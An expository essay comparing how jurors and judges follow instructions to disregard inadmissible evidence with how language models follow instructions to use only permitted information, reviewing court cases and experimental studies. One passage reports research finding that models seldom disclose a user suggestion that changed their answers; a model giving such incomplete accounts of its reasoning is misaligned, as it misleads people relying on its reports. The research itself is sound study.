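# Whether Jurors and Language Models Can Confine Their Reasoning to Permitted Evidence

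## Trials, language models and the rule to use only some of the evidence

In a jury trial, the rules of evidence determine what jurors may use to reach a verdict. Jurors sometimes hear things they may not use, and the judge then orders them to ignore what they heard. People who work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give similar orders, such as to answer only from one document, to reason as if it were still 2022, or to ignore an applicant's name. In both cases, the designated evidence base is the information that the decision maker may use for a given judgment, and excluded information is anything else the decision maker knows or has seen. Researchers have studied whether jurors can keep to the permitted evidence since the 1950s. The matching experiments on language models date mostly from 2025 and 2026.

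Suppose a juror in a murder trial hears a wiretap recording in which the defendant confesses, and the judge then strikes the recording. Whatever the judge's reason, the juror has to reach a verdict as if the recording did not exist. In *Inadmissible Evidence*, Creer, Kelley and colleagues (2021) gave students a written trial of this kind, adapted from a 1997 experiment by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers. Some students read that the judge had excluded the recording because it violated due process. Others read that it was too ambiguous to rely on.

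*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in much the same position. A researcher wants to test how well the model forecasts politics, using the 2024 US presidential election. The model's training text runs past the election, so the model has already learned the result and that Joe Biden withdrew from the race. The researcher therefore asks it for a probability based only on knowledge available before January 1, 2023.

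### Why courts exclude evidence

Trials in US federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, whose stated purpose includes "ascertaining the truth". Keeping relevant information from the people who decide the facts seems to conflict with that purpose, but courts have several reasons for doing it.

Some evidence is unreliable. The standard example is hearsay, a statement that someone made outside court and that a party now offers as proof of what it asserts. The speaker is not on the witness stand, so the other side cannot cross-examine and expose a lie or a mistake. Other evidence is prejudicial. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. The legal scholar David Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), describes the worry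 as twofold: jurors may react to such evidence emotionally, or they may think it proves more than it does. The ban on evidence about a defendant's character rests on this reasoning. (Sklansky doubts that the reasoning holds everywhere, and finds little sign that jurors overrate hearsay.)

The law also excludes some evidence because it was obtained improperly. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2024), bars from any trial the contents of an unlawfully intercepted conversation and any evidence derived from it. Courts exclude coerced confessions on similar grounds, even if they are true. These rules are meant to protect rights and discourage police misconduct, even if verdicts are less accurate as a result. Privileges, such as the one that protects what a client tells a lawyer, also put other aims ahead of accuracy.

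So a juror who ignores hearsay should end up closer to the truth, if the theory behind the rule is right. But ignoring a clear confession on an illegal wiretap will probably leave the juror further from it, and the juror may well realise this. Most restrictions on language models, like the wiretap rule, exclude information that would bring the answer closer to the truth. The election result that the model has to leave out is correct, and using it would improve the forecast but make it worthless as a test.

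Courts prefer to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury. Judges usually decide before trial whether to suppress what the police found in an illegal search, and Rule 104(c) requires them to hold any hearing on the admissibility of a confession without the jury present. Judges instruct jurors to disregard evidence when a witness blurts out something inadmissible, and to limit their use of evidence that is admissible for one purpose but not another.

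### Instructions to disregard and limiting instructions

An instruction to disregard, also called an admonition, takes an item of evidence out of the case completely, while a limiting instruction leaves it in but forbids one use of it. Under Rule 105, if evidence is admissible against one party or for one purpose but not for another, the court must restrict it accordingly when a party asks in time.

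Limiting instructions can require jurors to make fine distinctions. If the police question a suspect without giving the required warnings, the prosecution may still use the answers to show that the defendant is an unreliable witness, but the jury may not treat the same answers as evidence of guilt. A teaching note for trial lawyers from Stetson University, *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, describes a recorded interrogation in which the detective tells the suspect that the police are confident they have the right person. The only remedy then available was to tell jurors to use those words to understand the questioning and the suspect's replies, not as a reason to believe that the police were right.

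An instruction to use evidence for one question but not another is arguably harder to follow than an instruction to disregard it entirely. The juror has to think hard about the evidence for the first question and then reason about a closely related one as if the evidence were absent.

### The presumption that jurors follow instructions

American courts presume that jurors follow the judge's instructions. The Supreme Court has called this an "almost invariable assumption of the law", and it restated the presumption in *Samia v. United States* (2023). The presumption rests partly on respect for jurors, since the Court declines to assume that they are too ignorant to understand an instruction or too careless to obey it. It also has a practical justification, because so much of evidence law depends on admitting evidence for limited purposes that routine exceptions to the presumption would unsettle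 much of that law.

*Bruton v. United States* (1968) is the best-known case in which the Court refused to rely on the presumption. George Bruton and a man named Evans were tried together for armed postal robbery. Evans did not testify, but a postal inspector told the jury that Evans had confessed and had named Bruton as his accomplice. The jury could use the confession against Evans, but it was hearsay against Bruton, so the judge told the jury clearly and more than once to disregard it when deciding Bruton's guilt. The jury convicted both men. The appeals court threw out Evans's conviction because the police had questioned him without warnings, and he was later acquitted at a new trial. The appeals court upheld Bruton's conviction because of the judge's instruction.

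The Supreme Court reversed Bruton's conviction. Justice Brennan's majority opinion accepted that jurors can and will follow an instruction to disregard evidence in many cases, but held that in some settings the risk that they will fail is too high and the harm to the defendant too great. One such setting was a joint trial in which one defendant's confession accuses the other. The accusation was devastating, but it was also suspect because accomplices have a motive to shift blame, and Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine a man who never took the stand. Brennan drew on earlier judges who had thought it unrealistic to expect jurors to follow such instructions. Learned Hand had described the limiting instruction as asking for "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else", and Robert Jackson had called the belief in such instructions "unmitigated fiction".

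Justice White, dissenting, anticipated much of the later psychology. He wrote that people often disregard a claim relevant to a decision because they have good reason to distrust its source. He thought jurors could do the same with an accomplice's self-serving accusation, because they can see why it deserves no weight. He considered a defendant's own coerced confession much harder to disregard, since it may well be true and is excluded for reasons unrelated to its truth. He also pointed out that the majority had no new evidence that juries were less reliable than the Court had believed a decade earlier, when it upheld the same kind of instruction.

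White was right about the evidence. The majority conceded that nobody could determine whether Bruton's jury had ignored the confession. A single verdict cannot settle the question, because nobody knows what the same jury would have decided without the confession. Experimenters can study it by comparing groups of mock jurors. The Stetson note quotes a 2006 meta-analysis of more than 40 such studies, which found that evidence jurors were told to ignore still had a small but robust effect on their verdicts.

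Rule 105 is worded to avoid implying that instructions are always sufficient, but *Bruton* has remained an exception, which later decisions confined to confessions that directly accuse the other defendant. In *Samia*, a federal agent recounted one defendant's confession and replaced Adam Samia's name with "the other person". Samia argued that the rest of the trial made it obvious who that was. The Court held that the altered confession, with a limiting instruction, did not violate Samia's right to confront witnesses.

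Sklansky argues that instructions probably work imperfectly, and better in some conditions than in others. He rejects both parts of the usual view among lawyers, which is that instructions do not work and that courts have to pretend they do. Jurors cannot forget on command, he argues, but judges rarely ask them to. Judges instead ask jurors not to use something, which is a different task and one that judges claim to perform themselves whenever a legal rule makes some facts relevant and others irrelevant. His view seems a more useful starting point than either the courts' presumption or the lawyers' cynicism, because experiments can test how well instructions work and under what conditions.

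### Where a language model holds information

A language model's information is stored in two places. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. Whatever helps with prediction leaves a trace there, including grammar, arithmetic, and who won an election. Researchers call the factual part parametric knowledge. A given fact is typically spread over many weights that are also used for other things, so no one can look it up and cross it out like an entry in a list.

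The other place is the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers: the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and the conversation so far. The context changes with every request, while the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

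P(next token | context, weights),

and both kinds of information enter that one calculation. In the transformer design that most current models use, the model first turns each token of the context into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so that a question about the winner can draw on a name in a news article higher up. A further operation transforms the vector at each position using patterns stored in the weights, and this can supply a name that appears nowhere in the context. Both operations add their results to the same vector. By the final layer the vector that determines the next token is a mixture, with no label on any part of it to show whether it came from the article or from training.

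A context restriction is an instruction to use only certain information or to ignore certain information. The model processes it as more text in the context. The instruction can have an effect, because developers train models to follow instructions and the added words change what the later layers compute. But it does not stop the model from using its weights, which the model needs to read the instruction.

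### Three forms of restriction

Context restrictions are used in many kinds of work. A company whose chatbot answers questions about its products will usually tell it to use only the product manuals. Employers who screen job applications with a model may tell it to disregard names, ages or photographs, and a teacher may want an essay marked without regard to the student's earlier grades. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests loan decisions, emergency triage and grade appeals. Its loan rules depend on credit score and the ratio of debt to income, and it uses the courtroom term "inadmissible" for an applicant's story of personal hardship. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination in tasks that include lending and triage, has a prompt that tells the model to "consider only the information provided in the profile". The line is a control, written to match the length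 of another prompt and still read as a natural instruction, which suggests that such wording has become ordinary.

Researchers prefer to test models' forecasting on questions whose answers are already known, because waiting for real events to resolve can take years. But the newest models have learned from the most recent text, so there are few past events they have not already seen. Li and colleagues explain that an instruction to ignore everything after a given date would make a vast number of old questions usable, if the model could really comply. They test compliance by checking whether the model's accuracy falls to the level it reaches on events it cannot have seen.

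These uses come down to three forms of restriction, and each has a rough counterpart at trial.

| Restriction on the model | Typical case | Where the excluded information sits | Counterpart at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only these documents | A chatbot that answers from a product manual | Mainly in the weights | The duty to reach a verdict on the trial record alone |
| Act as if you did not know this | A forecast of an election already in the training text | In the weights | Pretrial publicity and a juror's private knowledge |
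| Ignore this item in front of you | A hardship story in a loan application | In the context | Stricken testimony |

The counterparts in the table match less closely than they appear to. Jurors who decide on the trial record still use their general knowledge of the world, and the law expects them to, since nobody could follow testimony about a car crash without knowing what cars do. A model confined to a set of documents likewise needs what it learned in training to read them. Neither restriction can exclude all outside knowledge, so someone has to decide where background knowledge ends and outside evidence begins. A criminal jury can also acquit when the permitted evidence is insufficient. A model has a fallback only if it will abstain, that is, decline to answer because the documents do not settle the question.

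Pretending not to know something raises a different difficulty. A juror who read about the case in a newspaper may be able to name the article and what it claimed. But what a model has learned about a major election comes from a huge number of texts, many of them about the consequences rather than the vote itself, so a model told to ignore the result can still infer it in many ways.

Stricken testimony is the closest match, because the juror and the model have each just taken in a specific item and been told to disregard it. But the juror has only a memory of the testimony, which may fade over a long trial. The hardship story stays word for word in the model's context, and the model can draw on it as it generates each token of its answer.

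## What it means to have set evidence aside, and how to measure it

Jurors or models told to ignore a piece of evidence can comply in any of four senses: they do not mention it, do not knowingly rely on it, give the same answer they would have given without it, or still make full use of the permitted evidence. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

### Four meanings of compliance

Surface compliance, which means not mentioning the excluded item, is the easiest kind to check and the least informative. A juror may privately decide that a wiretapped confession settles the case, vote guilty, and talk in the jury room only about the fingerprints. Models' answers can also leave out what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions together with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to finish with a line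 naming anything the answer depended on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven named it in only 1% to 31% of cases.

Mentioning an item does not prove that it had an effect, either. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, the models had to list what they had treated as irrelevant. Just over half of the responses to emotional applications listed things like hardship or distress, but the decisions barely changed.

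A juror can also avoid knowingly relying on the confession and still convict because of it. Suppose a coworker testifies that the defendant left early on the day of a theft. A juror who heard the confession finds this suspicious, though it would otherwise have seemed ordinary, and sincerely believes that the guilty vote rests on the coworker's testimony. This juror has tried to obey the judge, but would have voted differently without the confession. It is unclear what knowing reliance would mean for a language model, so experiments on models mostly test whether removing the item changes the answer.

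*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses "counterfactual invariance" to mean that the output stays the same when something irrelevant to the task changes. Zhou and colleagues test for this by removing a piece of information and having the model answer four more times. They count the information as influential if the model gave the answer it points to when the information was present, but gives that answer at most once without it. If the model still gives that answer three or four times, they conclude that it did not depend on the information. They leave two out of four unscored. The test distinguishes depending on the information from merely agreeing with it. This distinction matters for jurors too, since someone who convicts after hearing an excluded confession might have convicted on the other evidence. But the test only counts movement towards the answer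 that the information supports, so a model that overcorrected by moving away from that answer would pass.

Finally, an answer can be unaffected by the excluded item because nothing affects it, as with a lender who refuses every applicant regardless of hardship stories or credit scores. *The Paradox of Robustness* checks for this by changing facts that should alter the decision. For example, it raises one mortgage applicant's credit score from 672 to 700 where the rules require 680, so the right decision changes from refusal to approval. Across all changes of this kind, the models gave the right decision 82.2% of the time. The rate was 97% to 100% in four of the loan and triage cases, but only about half in two grade appeals that depended on what counted as adequate documentation. Without such a check, the finding that emotional stories had no effect might only have meant that the models gave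 the same decision whatever the facts.

### The three-group design

Researchers usually measure whether the answer is the same as it would have been by comparing three groups that judge the same case. One group never encounters the excluded information. Another encounters it with no instruction, and the last encounters it and is told to ignore it. If N, E and I are the shares of guilty verdicts in the never-exposed, exposed and instructed groups, then

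residual influence = I − N

closure = (E − I) / (E − N)

Residual influence is what remains of the item's effect after the instruction, and closure is the share of the effect that the instruction removed.

Suppose that 50% of jurors convict without hearing the item and 80% convict after hearing it. If 80% still convict when instructed to disregard it, closure, the fraction of the item's effect that the instruction removes, is 0. If 65% convict, closure is 0.5, and if 50% convict, it is 1. A rate of 86% gives a closure of −0.2, which is a backfire, because the instruction made the item more influential. A rate of 44% gives 1.2, which is overcorrection, because the instructed jurors convict less often than jurors who never heard the item. Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, proposed that overcorrection happens among jurors who are especially inclined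 to think hard about a problem.

Comparing a group told to disregard the evidence with a group that saw it but received no instruction shows whether the instruction had an effect. Whether that effect was large enough depends on how much the evidence still influences the instructed group, which can be measured only by comparison with a group that never saw it.

### The wiretap experiment

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, ran online experiments with 1,432 participants in the United States. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case of a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous, with six pieces of evidence pointing each way. Each participant then decided alone whether the man was guilty. Some participants also heard about a wiretapped phone call in which the defendant admitted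 taking the money. For some of them, the judge ruled the call inadmissible and told them to disregard it.

The researchers tried four versions of the instruction:

- The plain admonition said only that the wiretap was inadmissible and that jurors should disregard it.
- Another version gave the legal reason, which was that the police had no warrant and had violated the defendant's constitutional rights.
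- A third conceded that it is hard to disregard something one has heard, and asked jurors to make an effort in the interest of a fair trial.
- The last offered a bonus of $0.50 for reaching the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard the wiretap. (No court could do this, but the researchers wanted a strong test.)

Engel and colleagues report their results as odds. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a guilty verdict mean that 16 people in 17 convict, or 94%. Converted in this way, the results are:

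| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | |
| Wiretap, plain admonition | 82% | 31% |
| Wiretap, legal reason given | 83% | 30% |
| Wiretap, bonus for matching unexposed jurors | 75% | 50% |
| Wiretap, difficulty admitted | 74% | 52% |

All four instructions reduced guilty verdicts by more than chance would explain, but none brought the rate back to 56%. With the plain admonition, the residual influence was 26 percentage points.

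The ranking of the instructions is much less certain. Each instructed group had about 88 people, so the gap between the plain admonition and the version that admitted the difficulty is only about seven verdicts. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 31% closure is about plus or minus 25 points.

The result for the bonus is also hard to interpret. Since 56% of the unexposed participants convicted, a guilty verdict earned the bonus. Someone who ignored the wiretap and correctly guessed the majority verdict would have voted to convict, so the remaining guilty votes in this group don't necessarily show a failure to ignore the wiretap.

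The comparison is also weaker because the groups were recruited in separate waves. The theft group without a wiretap came from the first wave, the group with an uncorrected wiretap from the fourth, and the four instructed groups from the fifth. The researchers assigned people at random within a wave but not between waves, and the fourth and fifth waves, unlike the first, drew equally on people who had identified as Democrats and as Republicans. Some of the differences in the table could therefore reflect who took part. The large effect of the wiretap itself is probably real, because the fourth wave also included a version of the case with an added arson charge, in which the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the wiretap or not. In that version, guilty verdicts rose from about 53% without the wiretap to 95% with it. There is no similar check on the effect of the instructions.

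Closure also depends on the scale. The plain admonition cut the odds of conviction from 16 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1. With no wiretap, the odds were 1.3 to 1. The admonition therefore removed 77% of the effect measured in odds, but 49% measured in the logarithm of the odds, which statisticians often prefer. Percentage points seem best for verdicts because they measure the share of people who convict. But a closure calculated from verdicts should not be ranked against one calculated from something else, such as the accuracy of forecasts.

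### Prior convictions and a missing effect

The researchers originally planned to study the defendant's criminal record, which US courts usually keep from the jury, rather than wiretaps. They expected the record to have a strong effect that they could then try to remove, but it did not. They tried five versions, from a coworker's remark that the defendant had been convicted of trying to break into an apartment to a police officer's account of a theft on the same premises. Guilty verdicts ranged from about 47% to 61%, and no version differed from the 56% baseline by more than chance would explain.

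Engel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that merely learning of a similar conviction does not make laypeople more likely to convict in an ambiguous case. The journal version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026), says only that they failed to show a bias. The later wording is better supported, because a study with groups of around 80 people could easily miss an effect of a few points.

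This left the instructions with nothing to correct, which makes closure meaningless. About 53% of participants convicted after the coworker mentioned the conviction, and about 45% did so if the judge then told them to disregard it. With the 56% baseline, the formula gives a closure of −2.1. That would normally mean a severe backfire, yet the instructed participants were less likely to convict than either of the other groups. The formula divides by a difference of about three points, which may be pure noise. Closure is worth reporting only if the excluded information clearly had an effect.

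The instruction that mentioned the difficulty lowered guilty verdicts further, to about 40%. This looks like overcorrection, but the difference from the baseline is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### What can go wrong with the comparison

The formula assumes that the three groups differ only in what they heard and what they were told. Suppose the unexposed participants had judged a weaker case and convicted only 40% of the time. The closure of the plain admonition would then appear to be 22% instead of 31%, and its residual influence 42 points instead of 26, even though the instruction had worked just as well. Forecasting tests run this risk when their unexposed questions concern later events, and Li and colleagues had to check separately that the later questions were not simply harder.

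Closure also depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose that the 82% who convicted after the plain admonition could also have answered "I cannot decide", and that 26 of every 100 jurors switched from guilty to that answer. Then 56 would convict, 18 would acquit and 26 would abstain. Among all jurors, the guilty rate is 56% and closure is 1. Among those who reached a verdict, the guilty rate is 76% and closure is about a half. Neither figure is right, because some of the unexposed jurors would probably have abstained too if given the option.

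Abstaining is often the correct response for a model told to answer only from certain documents, so it makes more sense to offer every group that option and report abstentions as a separate outcome than to exclude abstention from the test.

Missing answers can distort results even when researchers didn't intend to allow them. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, one small model, Mistral-7B, appeared to become 2.6 percentage points stricter when it read an emotional story. But it gave no usable answer in 24.6% of the neutral cases, compared with 17.8% of the emotional ones. The paper calculates that this imbalance alone could have shifted the result by up to 5.8 points, so it treats the finding as only suggestive.

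An average over different kinds of evidence can also mislead. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral, but not if it was unusual. Averaging the two results would make it look as if jurors partly ignored both kinds. The forecasting instruction that Li and colleagues tested closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics.

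### What "reliably" should mean

Even within one kind of evidence, an average can stay the same while individual decisions change. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where half the users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have affected everybody, with half the users starting to click and the other half stopping. Comparing separate groups cannot distinguish these possibilities because each person sees only one design. It can only set limits on how many people the change affected.

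By the same reasoning, if 56% of jurors in the wiretap experiment convict without the wiretap and 82% convict after hearing it with a plain admonition, then at least 26% of verdicts depended on it. The true share could be higher. As many as 18% of jurors might have overcorrected, acquitting after the admonition when they would have convicted if they had never heard the wiretap. In that case, 44% must have moved from acquittal to conviction to produce the same totals, and 62% of verdicts would have depended on the excluded evidence. The true share is probably much closer to 26%, but the experiment cannot establish this.

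Researchers can count a model's changed decisions directly by giving it the same case with and without the excluded item. *The Paradox of Robustness* did this with 6,734 matched pairs of responses, in which one application contained an emotional story and the other a neutral passage of similar length. The average approval rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the decision changed in 194 pairs (2.9%). Slightly more than half of those changes went against the applicant.

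Some flips would have happened anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt and often reacts to trivial changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, as a control, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first figure is little evidence of gender bias. Counting flips also misses smaller effects. If a model's probability of answering yes falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer is still yes.

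By this standard, the 2.9% needs to be compared with how often two neutral passages lead to different decisions. The nearly even split between favourable and unfavourable flips suggests that most of them happened by chance. If so, the emotional stories caused few of the flips, though an applicant might still object to a loan decision that varies at random.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view of reliability, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. It asks whether a system behaves the same way when run again, withstands small changes, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe harm when it fails. The paper leaves severe harm out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average. In *Bruton*, the Supreme Court likewise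 gave weight to how much harm a failure would do.

The right standard depends on what the judgment is for. A researcher who scores a model on hundreds of old forecasting questions can mostly work with the average effect, because the score is an average. A defendant or a loan applicant gets one decision, and an opposite error in someone else's case doesn't help them. For decisions about individuals, "reliably" should mean that very few outcomes change beyond the level of noise, even with the kinds of evidence that are hardest to ignore. Researchers can test a model against that standard, but for jurors they can usually only bound the number of changed verdicts.

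## Experiments on jurors and judges told to disregard evidence

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 experiments, with 8,474 participants, on whether mock jurors can ignore evidence that a judge has excluded. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, whether prosecution or defence, and that an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling.

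The pooled result is more trustworthy than most of the experiments behind it, because they were small. The average study had about 177 participants. If researchers divide that many people among three or four groups, each group has about 50, and conviction rates then have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. (The 48 studies produced 175 separate tests, but many of these must have reused the same participants, so they count for less than 175 independent results would.)

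Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors gave extra weight to evidence that one side had contested and the judge had then admitted. An instruction to disregard evidence can therefore look more effective if the comparison group heard the judge overrule an objection. Suppose that 50% of jurors convict without the evidence, 70% convict if they hear it without any objection, and 80% convict if they hear the judge overrule an objection to it. If 65% convict after an instruction to disregard it, closure is 25% measured against the jurors who heard no objection, and 50% measured against those who heard one overruled.

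An average over 48 studies shows little about when instructions fail. Three of the better-known experiments each varied one factor that might matter: the strength of the other evidence, which side the excluded evidence favoured, or how unusual that evidence was.

### The strength of the other evidence

In 1973 the psychologists Stanley Sue, Ronald Smith and Cathy Caldwell tested how a tape recording that incriminated the defendant affected mock jurors. Some read a weak case against him and others a strong one. According to Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski's *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), the recording biased jurors when the other evidence was weak, and the judge's instruction to disregard it was ineffective. When the other evidence was strong, the recording had no effect on verdicts, whatever the judge did.

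Wistrich and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it easier to ignore information they do not need for a sound decision. It is doubtful that the strong case shows this. If the recording made no difference whatever the judge did, the instruction had nothing to correct, as with the prior convictions that Engel and colleagues tested. The result for the weak case is more useful, because there the recording could change the verdict and the instruction failed to prevent it.

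Appeals courts rarely step in when this happens, because they let a verdict stand if they consider the error harmless. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count showing that appeals courts reversed only sixteen verdicts for wrongly admitted evidence in 1990, when federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year. A defendant in a close case therefore depends heavily on the instruction to disregard evidence.

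The experiment itself may not be solid. Sklansky notes that an unpublished study failed to reproduce its results.

### Evidence for conviction and evidence for acquittal

Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, ran a more realistic experiment than most. They paid 288 junior college students $5 each for a two-hour session in which they watched a videotaped trial of a defendant accused of robbing a liquor store and murdering its owner. Each student gave a verdict alone, then deliberated in a group of six, which gave its own verdict.

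The researchers made three versions of the trial: one with inadmissible evidence supporting conviction, one with inadmissible evidence supporting acquittal, and one with neither. They also varied whether the judge stressed the defendant's right to due process or the importance of an accurate verdict, but this made no difference.

Jurors who heard inadmissible evidence for acquittal were less likely to convict than jurors who heard no inadmissible evidence, but those who heard inadmissible evidence for conviction were not significantly more likely to convict. Jurors therefore appeared to ignore evidence against the defendant but not evidence in his favour. However, the evidence for conviction might not have influenced them even if they had been free to use it. The experiment could not test this, because every juror who heard inadmissible evidence was also told that it was inadmissible.

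Thompson and colleagues did not know the reason for the asymmetry, but the burden of proof may explain it. Jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a single fact in the defendant's favour may be enough to change a vote, while one more fact against him may add little. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence for either side kept some of its influence, so the asymmetry is not a general rule.

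The jurors also misjudged how the evidence had affected them. Those who heard the evidence for conviction thought it had influenced their verdicts, and those who heard the evidence for acquittal thought it had not, but the verdicts suggest the opposite.

The jurors in this experiment also rated the admissible evidence as equally strong whether or not they had heard the inadmissible evidence. This counts against a popular explanation of why instructions fail, which is that an excluded item changes how jurors interpret everything else, so that ordinary testimony starts to look suspicious. At least in this trial, the excluded evidence for acquittal seems to have affected the verdict more directly.

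### Neutral and unusual evidence

Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, asked whether some testimony is hard to ignore because it is unusual. Their participants listened to an audio recording of a theft trial. In four versions, a witness gave testimony that helped the prosecution. The details were either neutral or unusual, and the judge ruled them either admissible or inadmissible. A control group did not hear the testimony. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with details unusual in meaning and then with details unusual in form.

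In both experiments, jurors ignored neutral testimony when the judge ruled it inadmissible. Jurors who heard unusual inadmissible testimony favoured conviction more than did both the control group and jurors who heard the neutral version.

The comparison between the two inadmissible versions is especially useful because both groups received testimony for the same side and the same kind of ruling. It suggests that a witness's wording can affect whether an instruction works. The rules of evidence, however, treat a bland remark and a strange one alike if both are inadmissible for the same reason, and a witness who blurts something out may well phrase it strangely.

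### Pretrial publicity

Jurors sometimes learn about a case before the trial starts from news coverage, which courts call pretrial publicity. Judges usually respond by telling jurors to decide only on what they hear in court. The coverage may include inadmissible material, and jurors who saw it have it in mind from the first witness onwards.

*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 effects, found that coverage hostile to a defendant made people more likely to think them guilty, while favourable coverage had the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime, whether the case was real, what the control group had read, and whether the researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. An earlier meta-analysis, from 1999, also found that negative publicity increased guilty verdicts (The Jury Expert, 2014).

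These figures measure the effect of the coverage, and a large effect does not by itself prove that an instruction to disregard it would fail. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) summarises an experiment with deliberating mock jurors and concludes that judges have only limited success when they ask jurors to put coverage out of their minds or order them to decide on the facts.

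Deliberation can reduce some biases from pretrial coverage and spread others. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes mock juries whose members had read coverage hostile to the defendant, coverage hostile to the prosecution, or no coverage. After deliberating, jurors who had read coverage hostile to the defendant were less likely to vote guilty than before, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing. But on mixed juries, jurors who had read coverage hostile to the prosecution passed their bias on to jurors who had not, so the influence that favoured the defendant persisted, as it did in the liquor store trial.

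The main objection to this research is that participants have less time to forget than real jurors do. Jon Bruschke, whose criticisms appear in Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited*, points out that six months to two years often pass between a defendant's arraignment and trial. Experimenters typically wait only weeks. Bruschke argues that this and other features of the studies all inflate the measured effect.

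Newer experiments partly answer the objection. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), publicity still made participants more likely to convict when they watched a murder trial an average of nine days after reading it. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) compared people who had come across coverage of a case in everyday life with people who read it for the experiment. The coverage's slant affected both groups about equally, which suggests the effect is not just a product of the laboratory. However, nine days is much shorter than six months, and the laboratory results probably exaggerate the effect of old coverage on a typical trial.

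### Judges

In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge rules on whether evidence is admissible and then decides the case. The judge has to read a confession before excluding it. American courts presume that judges can ignore evidence they have excluded, and many lawyers think judges do this better than jurors because judges have legal training and understand why the rules exist.

Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. They included state trial judges, federal district judges and federal magistrate judges, and their average time on the bench ranged from 7 to 14 years across the conferences. Each judge read short written cases and decided them alone. For each case, the researchers compared judges who never saw the inadmissible information with judges who saw it and should have ignored it. In most of the cases, the second group first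 had to rule on whether the information was admissible. For those cases, the table gives the later decisions of the judges who excluded it. Damages are shown as median awards.

| What some judges learned | Decision | Judges who did not learn it | Judges who learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had asked for $175,000 in settlement talks | Damages | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| The plaintiff had asked for $10 million in settlement talks | Damages | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
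| The plaintiff had admitted to a lawyer that the claim was unfounded | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| The plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| A drug offender had endangered a minor | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| A police search had found drugs and a murder weapon | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
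| The defendant had confessed after police refused him a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The judges failed to ignore settlement demands, privileged conversations, sexual history, old convictions, and facts that the prosecution had promised not to use at sentencing, though the result for old convictions was only marginally significant. They apparently managed to ignore the outcome of the search and the confession.

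The settlement demands influenced awards through anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. The plaintiff was a teacher who had lost an arm, and the materials reminded the judges that settlement talks are inadmissible. Judges who saw the $10 million demand awarded an average of $2.2 million, compared with $808,000 for those who saw no demand. The medians are a better guide than these averages, which are unstable because a few judges made very large awards. Two groups who heard no figure averaged $808,000 and $1.4 million in essentially the same case.

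The privileged conversation came up in a contract dispute in which a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. The judges heard a tape of him admitting to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Two-thirds of the judges correctly ruled that the tape was privileged, and most of those then rejected his claim.

The remaining third ruled that the studio could have the tape, and the comparison in the table leaves them out. This could distort the result, because the researchers assigned the tape at random but each judge chose how to rule on it. Judges who excluded the tape may have differed from the others to begin with. But of all the judges who heard the tape, 28% ruled for the consultant, almost the same as the 29% in the table. The same check on the sexual history case gives a conviction rate of 17% instead of 20%. The choice of which judges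 to count therefore explains little of either effect.

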